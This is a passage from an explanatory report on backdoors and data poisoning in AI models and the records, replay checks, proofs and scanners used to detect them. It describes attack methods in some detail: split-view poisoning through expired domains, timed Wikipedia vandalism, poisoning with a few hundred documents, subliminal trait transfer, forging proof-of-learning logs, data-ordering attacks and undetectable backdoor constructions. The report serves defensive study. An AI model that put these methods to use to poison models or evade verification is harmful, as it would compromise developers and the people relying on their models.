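All four models labelled "backdoored" had backdoors, so that label looks informative. "Suspicious" was much less useful, since only one of the 18 models with that label had a backdoor. The scanner didn't label any model "clean", so a company that accepted only models with that label would have rejected all 22.

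These results may also overstate the scanner's accuracy, because Tanveer refined its rules using the same models and some of the backdoored files were variants of one another. Even if the models had all been new, finding no false positives among 17 clean ones would be statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 16%.

The scanner also depends on the backdoor doing something recognisable, such as the requests to open Notepad or a calculator that Tanveer describes. When Tanveer planted ordinary text in GPT-2 instead, the scanner rated that model only "suspicious". A backdoor that inserted a subtle mistake into code, or changed one historical fact as PoisonGPT did, might also avoid the strongest label.

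Another blind test looks for backdoor text that the model memorised in training and sometimes outputs without the trigger. Tanveer tried a version of this test on two backdoored models. The planted phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from the model trained on poisoned data, but in none from the model whose weights were edited directly.

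## Dataset records: which kinds of poisoning they expose

A developer who signs a model's weights also signs any backdoor that the model learned from its training data. To prevent that kind of backdoor, someone has to find the poisoned data before training. Some dataset records help with this far more than others, mainly because they are far more detailed.

### Four levels of detail

For a dataset of captioned photographs, the coarsest record names only a source, such as a published image collection. A finer record lists the web address of every picture, and a still finer one adds a hash of each picture, which the dataset's makers compute when they collect it. The finest record is a full history of each item, covering who created it, who changed it and when, and which programs processed it.

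| Record | Poisoning it can expose | Poisoning it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Named source | Data from a source with a known problem | Bad items in a trusted source |
| List of addresses | Items from a website with a known problem | Content that changes after the makers list it |
| Hash of each item | Any change after the makers compute the hash | Items that were already bad by then |
| Full history of each item | Items with a suspicious author, edit or generating program | Items with a false or ordinary-looking history |

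Even the coarsest record can be enough for scoping, as it would have been for the models trained on LAION-5B.

### Pictures that change after indexing

Hashes work best against the attack that *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls split-view poisoning. Publishers of large image datasets often release only web addresses and captions, because the pictures take too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then some owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy an expired name and put different pictures at the old addresses.

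In 2023, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million, for $60. Older datasets had a larger share of their pictures on expired domains. The share was about 6.5% for PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, compared with 0.7% for LAION-400M. New datasets were vulnerable too, because they take so long to build that some domains expire before release. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

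Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The model mislabelled a chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time.

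A hash check stops this attack completely, provided the dataset's makers computed the hashes before the swap and the user's software discards any picture that doesn't match its hash.

This has worked only in principle so far, and nobody has caught a real attacker this way. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions 3M, a Google dataset from 2018, for signs of the attack. They found one suspicious domain, but a speculator had bought it and was serving advertisements in place of the pictures.

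### The cost of harmless changes

Websites often resize, crop and recompress their pictures, and each of these changes alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files for Conceptual Captions 3M and compared them with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required matching hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the available pictures. Almost all of these mismatches were probably false alarms, since the search for hijacked domains had found no attack.

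A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of the data. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so these hashes offer little security. Storing the pictures centrally would solve the problem, but it would bring the storage costs and legal risks that publishers wanted to avoid.

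Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and by 2024 six, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, came with cryptographic hashes of their images. For some datasets, the researchers' own backup hashes come from "near-original" data, so they can't reveal images swapped before that copy was saved. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

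PubFig and FaceScrub, another collection of faces, already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. The researchers have since added a verification option to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to turn it on.

### Poison that was there from the start

A hash can't expose content that was already bad when the dataset's makers collected it. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and many developers train on these copies. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but if an attacker makes an edit just before the copying program reaches the article, the edit stays in that copy permanently. The copy will still match its published hash, because the makers computed the hash from the vandalised text.

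Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. The median for other languages was 8.2%. Wikipedia would probably have blocked the attacker's accounts long before they poisoned that many articles, but an attacker would need to poison only a tiny fraction of that number.

A full edit history, such as Wikipedia's, can catch this kind of poisoning. It gives the time of every edit, so a developer can check whether editors soon reverted the version in the copy. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold back each copy and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught in time from 50% to 90%.

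Most of the web has no public edit log. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a malicious reader comment would end up in a training set. They simulated such comments on saved pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most pretraining text. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. About 71.9% of the simulated comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of pages on which a malicious comment would reach the training set. This is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters they used.

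Suppose one of those comments is under a local newspaper article. The newspaper is a respectable source, the address is correct, and the hash matches what the crawler collected. As with the contaminated heparin, the record begins after the contamination. To be useful here, the record would have to show which text on the page came from the newspaper and which came from a commenter.

### How few documents it takes

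*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously measured poison as a percentage, which suggested that large models were safer because an attacker would have to plant far more text.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the training data. They also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text for the two smaller models. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

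The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. The researchers measured how unpredictable the model's writing became after the trigger and counted a rise of more than 50 on their scale as a success.

Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 documents, and the score rose by more than 200, but the attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model was about as easy to poison as the smallest, even though 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its training text and the smallest was trained on less than a twentieth as much text.

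A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is a nuisance, not a serious threat. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the models, and they didn't test whether it would survive realistic fine-tuning. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

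A more dangerous backdoor seems to need many more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the text), and then fine-tuned them on clean data. In the most successful version, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a weaker type of trigger, the rate was 20.0% in one training run and 1.4% in another with only 2,500 poisoned documents.

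These results make 250 documents a poor estimate of what every attack requires, but they are not reassuring, because the backdoor survived with 2,500 poisoned documents, still only about one in 200,000. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. The poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and 58.3%, respectively, after pretraining.

It is unclear whether still larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that their attack became more effective as models grew. Graf and colleagues, who planted preferences for particular companies, found that larger models lost more of the effect during fine-tuning. Both findings could be right, since learning a fixed command is very different from learning a mild preference. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison changes during training. The order of the data may therefore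 matter too, and a dataset record doesn't show it.

Adding clean data isn't a reliable remedy either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) examines fine-tuning that teaches models to answer "Michael" in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough to teach Qwen3-8B the behaviour, but 400 were not. Gemma-3-4b-it needed a few thousand. With no clean data, 15,000 poisoned examples failed to teach Gemma the behaviour at all. Over a wide range of amounts, both models learned it only when the researchers mixed in clean examples.

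### Checking documents at random

Suppose 250 of the 100 million documents in a dataset are poisoned. A randomly chosen document then has a 1 in 400,000 chance of being poisoned, so the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − 1/400,000)ⁿ. That is about 2.5% for 10,000 checks, and reaching 95% takes about 1.2 million. At a minute per document, 1.2 million checks would take one person 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work.

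This assumes that the auditor recognises every poisoned document. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs twice as many checks. On average, 1.2 million checks would find only three of the 250 poisoned documents, so finding the rest would take a separate search.

Software can read all 100 million documents, and its false alarms do little harm. If a filter wrongly rejects 0.1% of good documents, the developer loses about 100,000 of them, a negligible loss. Missed documents are a bigger problem. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter catches 90%, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues also found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than more conspicuous poison that imitated conversations with an AI agent.

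Records can help an auditor decide where to look. Suppose the records identify every page that has reader comments, and these pages make up 3.4% of the dataset, as they did in Graf and colleagues' sample. If all 250 poisoned documents are among these 3.4 million pages, the auditor needs to check about 41,000 pages instead of 1.2 million for a 95% chance of finding one. One person could do that in about four months. But if the attacker poisoned the dataset some other way, the auditor will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the dataset is clean.

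### Harm that no single item contains

Inspecting items one by one doesn't help if every item is harmless on its own. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an example of this, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a "student", a second copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

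Researchers have since found that traits other than a preference for owls can spread this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which student models acquired a teacher's backdoor. An auditor could read every list of numbers in such a dataset and find nothing objectionable.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount *d*. The teacher's output on a given input changes by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards copying that output, its weights move in the direction *JᵀJd*. The dot product of this direction with *d* is *dᵀJᵀJd*, the squared length of *Jd*, so it can't be negative.

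Copying the teacher on any subject tends to pull the student towards whatever changed the teacher. If the student started from different weights than the teacher, its *J* is different and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof covers only one small step of copying the teacher's full output, which is very different from ordinary training on text.

The practical conditions are disputed. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues obtained it only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains an adapter instead of all the weights, and only with optimizers that scale each weight's update separately. They also found that a trait usually spread only if it could be produced by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity.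 Four of the 16 animal preferences they tried on Qwen2.5-7B failed that test, and none of those four spread.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13.0%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

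The most recent results suggest the opposite. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. In one small model, it reports transfer even when the researchers trained all the weights with the simplest optimizer. These experiments used raw pretrained models rather than chat models, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden preferences could pass between model families and survive data filtering. It recommends combining provenance records with audits of both the dataset and the finished model.

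A shared base model is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but a different one doesn't prove the data is safe. In either case, a record of which model generated the data shows the developer a risk that isn't visible in the numbers. The developer can refuse data from a model of unknown history or, if the teacher later turns out to have a backdoor, find every dataset it produced.

A useful record would have to include the teacher's instructions and any fine-tuning it had received, as well as its name. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the data that spread a love of cats and the harmless comparison data came from the same model, and only the system prompt differed. A record that said "generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct" would have been true of both datasets, and so would a hash of the teacher's weights.

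Auditors may be able to check whether a supplier recorded the teacher's prompt honestly by approximately reconstructing the prompt from the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that does this by analysing the whole dataset, and it works even for datasets that did not change the student.

### How accurate are dataset records?

The best evidence comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers who trace datasets to their origins. In their first audit, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that licences on popular hosting sites were missing more than 70% of the time and wrong more than 50% of the time.

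A licence is one of the easiest things to record, since the original author has often stated it in a single line. If hosting sites so often get licences wrong, their records of who wrote or edited each item are probably no better, though a wrong licence doesn't mean that a dataset is poisoned.

The group's later audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, although more than 80% of the underlying content in widely used datasets had restrictions on commercial use. Those restrictions disappeared from the records as people collected and repackaged the material. A warning about a poisoned source could be lost in the same way.

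Nathanson and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to complete an AI bill of materials for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the questions required information that was unpublished or unverified. They recommend recording each entry's source and how much confidence it deserves, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer. An auditor can then at least see which information is missing.

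### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025, largely with copyright holders in mind. Developers must name the large public datasets they used. For text and pictures they collected from the web themselves, they must give the collection period and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

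The template doesn't require individual web addresses, hashes or edit histories, so the summary is a named-source record with a partial list of websites. It could not expose split-view poisoning or a malicious comment, because an expired hobbyist domain with a handful of pictures would almost certainly be too small to appear, and a large newspaper's domain would appear whether or not its comments were poisoned.

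The summary would be more useful after someone had found a problem. If a large public dataset turned out to be poisoned, anyone could search the published summaries for models trained on it. Under the template, developers also name the models that generated their synthetic training data, which would help if one of those models turned out to have a backdoor. They aren't asked for the instructions those models were given, so a reader could not tell the cat-loving teacher from the harmless one.

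## Training records and proofs: backdoors planted during training

Developers write the EU summary themselves, along with most other records of how they trained a model. This is a problem if the person who plants a backdoor also writes the record, or can edit it. Suppose an employee adds a few hundred poisoned documents to a training run and leaves them off the list of training data. Nobody reading the list could tell that they were missing, even if the list had a valid signature.

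An outsider could catch this employee by checking the record against the training, because the listed data would not produce exactly the published weights. The same check would not catch a colleague who put the poisoned documents into a dataset that the record lists, because that record accurately describes how the developer trained the model.

Researchers have tried three ways to make training records checkable. A verifier can repeat part of the training, the developer can train on chips that sign a statement of what they ran, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof of the computation.

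### Repeating part of the training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to settle disputes over stolen models. The real owner should be able to show how the model was trained, which a thief with only the finished weights should be unable to do.

Training changes the weights in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights, at regular intervals. The developer also logs which examples were in each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, and signs and timestamps it to prevent later changes.

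The verifier first checks that the initial weights look random or come with a proof of their own. It then loads a checkpoint, repeats the logged steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, even when the developer is honest, so the verifier must accept small differences. To save work, the verifier repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most, since a forger would probably need some large jumps.

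Jia and colleagues tested this on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, which they trained for 78,000 steps each. When they repeated a single step of ResNet-20's training, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models. When they repeated the whole run, it was about 96%, so the verifier has to check training in short stretches. One checkpoint per pass through the data was enough, and many developers save that many anyway. But for a model with 100 billion weights, a thousand checkpoints take 200 terabytes of storage at two bytes per weight.

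Researchers soon found ways to pass the check without doing the training. Zhang and colleagues placed fake checkpoints along a straight line from invented starting weights to the stolen final ones, so close together that each gap fell within the verifier's tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included all seven inventors of the method, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack worked only against a verifier with lax settings. They devised attacks that needed less computation and worked more generally. For instance, a forger who knows that the verifier repeats only the steps with the largest changes can control which steps it checks. The group concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

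*SciCheck* (2026) prevents a forger from controlling which training segments the verifier repeats. The developer hashes the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data) into one short value and posts it on a public ledger. A random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments the verifier will repeat. The developer can delete the checkpoints not needed for those segments, which saves storage.

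Random selection works well against widespread tampering. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the verifier repeats 100. If an insider tampered with 250 segments, the verifier has about a 92% chance of repeating at least one of them. If the insider tampered with only one, the chance is 1%. Even when the verifier repeats a tampered segment, they will notice only if the tampering changed the weights by more than the tolerance.

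That last condition is the main difficulty with backdoors. A thief forging a proof of learning wants to avoid training the model, so most of the forged record is false. But an insider planting a backdoor can carry out the whole run honestly except for a few poisoned documents.

### Which false claims about data can a verifier catch?

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) studied developers who lie about their data. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and divided the run into 18 segments, with a checkpoint after each. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

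Their main test relies on a model being unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, an advantage that fades as training continues. If the developer tells the truth, each checkpoint should show the largest advantage on the segment of training data just before it. The verifier can test this with 1% of the documents.

The test caught several kinds of lie. One was joining the beginning of one training run to the end of another to hide what the second model learned early. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. The test also caught fake checkpoints interpolated along a straight line, because they lacked the usual pattern of memorization. It gave a warning when the developer claimed to have used data it had skipped, even if only 5% of a segment was missing, but the verifier would have to rerun training on that segment to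 confirm the omission.

Hidden additions are harder to catch because a verifier can't test a model's memory of documents the verifier has never seen. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single segment, either 50% more web text or 5% more text consisting of computer code. The memory test didn't detect either addition. The weights changed more than usual in that segment, but a developer could hide this by skipping a similar amount of declared data. When the researchers retrained the segment on only the declared data, they got noticeably different weights.

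Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't spot inserted backdoors and would miss a modest addition of data to a few segments, but they give no exact threshold. The smallest addition they tested, 5% of one segment, was about 0.3% of the whole run. The 250 documents that were enough to backdoor a 13-billion-parameter model made up a share of its training text more than 1,700 times smaller than that 0.3%.

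The memory tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. That figure excludes the computation needed to repeat segments of training, which is the only part of the method that confirms a hidden addition.

### Exact replay

Verifiers cannot demand a perfect match, so they must allow some difference, which attackers can exploit. *ReplayAudit* (2026) warns that an attacker can accumulate small changes that each stay within the allowed difference. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, a 2023 paper on forged training logs, describes a related method in which the forger replaces the logged examples with others that change the weights in almost the same way.

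Exact matches are difficult because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A training run involves vast numbers of such sums, and different chips do them in different orders.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) solved this by fixing the order of every sum, which slows the computation somewhat. They also standardised the rounding, the random numbers and the sequence of the training data. They pretrained a 1.61-billion-parameter language model this way and published its data, code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and should get the same result down to the last bit.

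Even one extra document in a batch would almost certainly stop a repeat of that training step from matching the record, however few documents the backdoor needs. But someone has to repeat that particular step. Repeating the whole run is too much for one ordinary machine, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers check different steps and together cover all of it.

OPEN-1B seems to be the largest language model whose entire pretraining outsiders can check exactly. *ReplayAudit* applies exact replay to fine-tuning, though its tests used matching hardware and software for the original run and the replay.

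### Attested hardware

Replay usually requires the developer to show its data to the verifier. Attested hardware avoids this by giving the verifier a statement signed by the processor that ran the training. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key. When the training job starts, the processor hashes the program and runs it in protected memory, which the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The program hashes the data it reads and the weights it produces, and the signed statement links all these hashes.

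The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the program's hash with that of code the verifier has reviewed. This takes very little work because nobody has to repeat the training. The main drawback for the developer is slower training, because the chips have to encrypt the data that passes between them.

NVIDIA has offered a protected mode on its data-centre chips since the H100, so the method could in principle cover very large models. No developer seems to have published an attestation for the full pretraining of a leading model, so it is hard to say how large a training run the method has been used for.

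The guarantee also depends on keeping the signing key secret from people with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 attached to a server's memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel's protected processors and could then forge attestations. A remote attacker would struggle to do this, but an insider at the developer might have access to the server room.

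### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip. The developer publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the contents of the data and the weights without revealing them. Software then translates every calculation in the training run into equations and produces a proof that the committed data and weights satisfy them. The verifier can check the proof quickly without seeing the data or the weights.

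Producing the proof is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network far smaller than a modern language model. At that rate, a run of 78,000 steps, like those in the ResNet tests, would take more than two years to prove.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only the training of a small adapter. For the smaller of two adapters, each step takes about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps take roughly two days. A laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. The proof does not cover the training of the much larger base model.

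Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a finished model scores on test text, and their method reaches 13 billion parameters. The developer commits to the weights before the verifier chooses the text, so the developer can't tailor the model to the test. The developer then proves the score, which takes 131 seconds for the main operations at that size. But the proof doesn't show which data the model learned from, and a backdoored model would pass unless the test text happened to contain the trigger.

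### A true record of a poisoned run

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that a certain program, given certain data, produced certain weights. If the data were poisoned, the proof is still valid even though the model has the backdoor, much as TanStack's malicious packages had valid attestations.

A proof would still make an insider's job harder. The poison would have to be in the declared data, where a colleague or auditor might find it, and the insider could not later deny that it was there. This helps most when the dataset is public, as OPEN-1B's is. If the dataset is private and the verifier sees only hashes, the poison can stay as well hidden as it would without a proof.

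### Data order and random numbers

A list of clean documents and a correct training program do not rule out a backdoor either, because an attacker can plant one by choosing the order of the data. Shumailov and colleagues described this attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021). Each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. The attacker looks for batches of clean examples that push the weights in nearly the same direction as poisoned examples would, so an auditor could inspect every example without finding anything wrong.

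The developer therefore has to commit to the data order before training, and must not be able to choose it freely. Choi and colleagues suggest computing the order from the data. The developer hashes every item, combines the hashes with a number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public algorithm turns the seed into both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character of one document changes the order of the entire dataset unpredictably. This makes it very hard to craft an example for a particular moment in training, because the developer can't know in advance when the model will train on it.

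The developer can still try different numbers until it likes the result, but this gives it far less control than arranging the batches by hand. A bigger limitation is that all the data, or at least a large block of it, must be known before the model trains on it. Choi and colleagues say the scheme doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during training.

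### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last few digits of the amount.

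A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

One version of the theorem covers any classifier, but it assumes that the investigator can only submit inputs and see the answers. The company builds a signature checker into the model, which treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its answer. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so no feasible amount of testing will set off the backdoor. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and it assumes nothing else. Someone who inspected the weights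 might notice the checker, but still couldn't find an input that triggered it.

In the strongest version, the investigator has the full weights and the training data and still can't detect the backdoor. This version covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer. One kind computes

sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where *x* is the input, the *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. A dishonest company chooses the *gᵢ* so that, for a secret vector *k*, every *gᵢ·k* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The whole sum changes sign, and so does the decision.

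To anyone who doesn't know *k*, the *gᵢ* look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the difference would require efficiently solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are so hard that they use them to design encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one-layer networks of a more common type, called ReLU networks. It relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern hidden in noisy data.

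A verifier who replayed this company's training would find that everything matched, because the company used the agreed data and program and every step gives the recorded result. To rule out the backdoor, the verifier has to make sure that the random numbers really are random. The verifier could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. A seed computed from the data, as Choi and colleagues propose, should also block this attack, since the company could no longer choose the *gᵢ* directly.

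### How far does the theorem reach?

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, which is too broad when an investigator has the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the strongest version of the result applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A language model has many layers, and training normally changes all of them.

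Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it works. This technique is far too slow for practical use. The honest models in their proof also have to contain scrambled programs, so the result doesn't describe models that anyone trains today. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) lists several other constructions that have evaded particular defences, but none has a proof that all defences must fail.

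*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends earlier results to deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training and strongly compresses the input, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. Again, the attacker changes only the random numbers in the first layer, but this backdoor instead lets the attacker find two very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

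Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that, in the 2022 construction based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than those made with the key. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no special power.

A result from October 2026 is more encouraging for defenders. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can only poison the data, by labelling some examples according to a secret trigger rule. The training program has to learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same program and learn it equally well. So if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training run can't learn it either.

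Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the easy case, the trigger was a list of 16 numbers in which one secret position held a value of at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both sides' models did no better than chance, although the attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples.

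The defender needs a representative set of triggered inputs, which investigators rarely have before someone discovers the backdoor. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret key. A checkable training record could rule out the first two methods and so push an attacker towards the kind of backdoor that defenders can reconstruct.

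### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except that someone has sabotaged its answer to 30 + 40. A cautious user can avoid asking for that sum directly by picking a random number, say 17, and asking for 30 + 17 and 40 − 17. The program answers 47 and 23, and the user then asks for 47 + 23, which gives 70. The attacker could not have predicted these questions. If the program also gets a small share of other sums wrong, the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

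This works because the rules of arithmetic connect the answer to one question with the answers to many others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose true answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a simple enough set of yes-or-no rules. The user must know that the task has this kind of structure, but doesn't need to see the weights or assume anything about the model's maker. Nobody seems to have found a comparable structure in writing code or answering questions.

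### Scanning for triggers

When there is no clean copy of a language model to compare it with, the remaining option is to test the model directly. In 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack. Like one of Tanveer's tests, it gets the model to produce text without a specific prompt, which may reveal memorised poisoned examples. It then finds recurring pieces of text and ranks them as possible triggers by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another.

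*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner was less reliable on six models backdoored to write insecure code, where the output varies, but it still found a working trigger for most of them.

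This result is much better than that of Tanveer's scanner, which rated all 17 clean models "suspicious". But 13 clean models is a small sample, and zero false alarms among them would be statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. Unlike a training record, this scanner can also find a backdoor that came from declared data, because its detection doesn't depend on how the trigger got into the model.

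The scanner depends on the model having memorised the trigger and being willing to repeat it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated it. The experiment tested only this assumption, but a method that searches for recurring strings is poorly suited to a trigger that consists of a tone or a situation. Tanveer's results suggest another gap, since a model with directly edited weights never produced the planted phrase unprompted.

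Complicated triggers also cause trouble for other scanning methods. Kaneko used an older one, Piccolo, on backdoors that required several strings to appear together. Piccolo's examples were good enough to reconstruct rules with up to eight strings, but with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave Piccolo the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, which a real investigator would have to guess.

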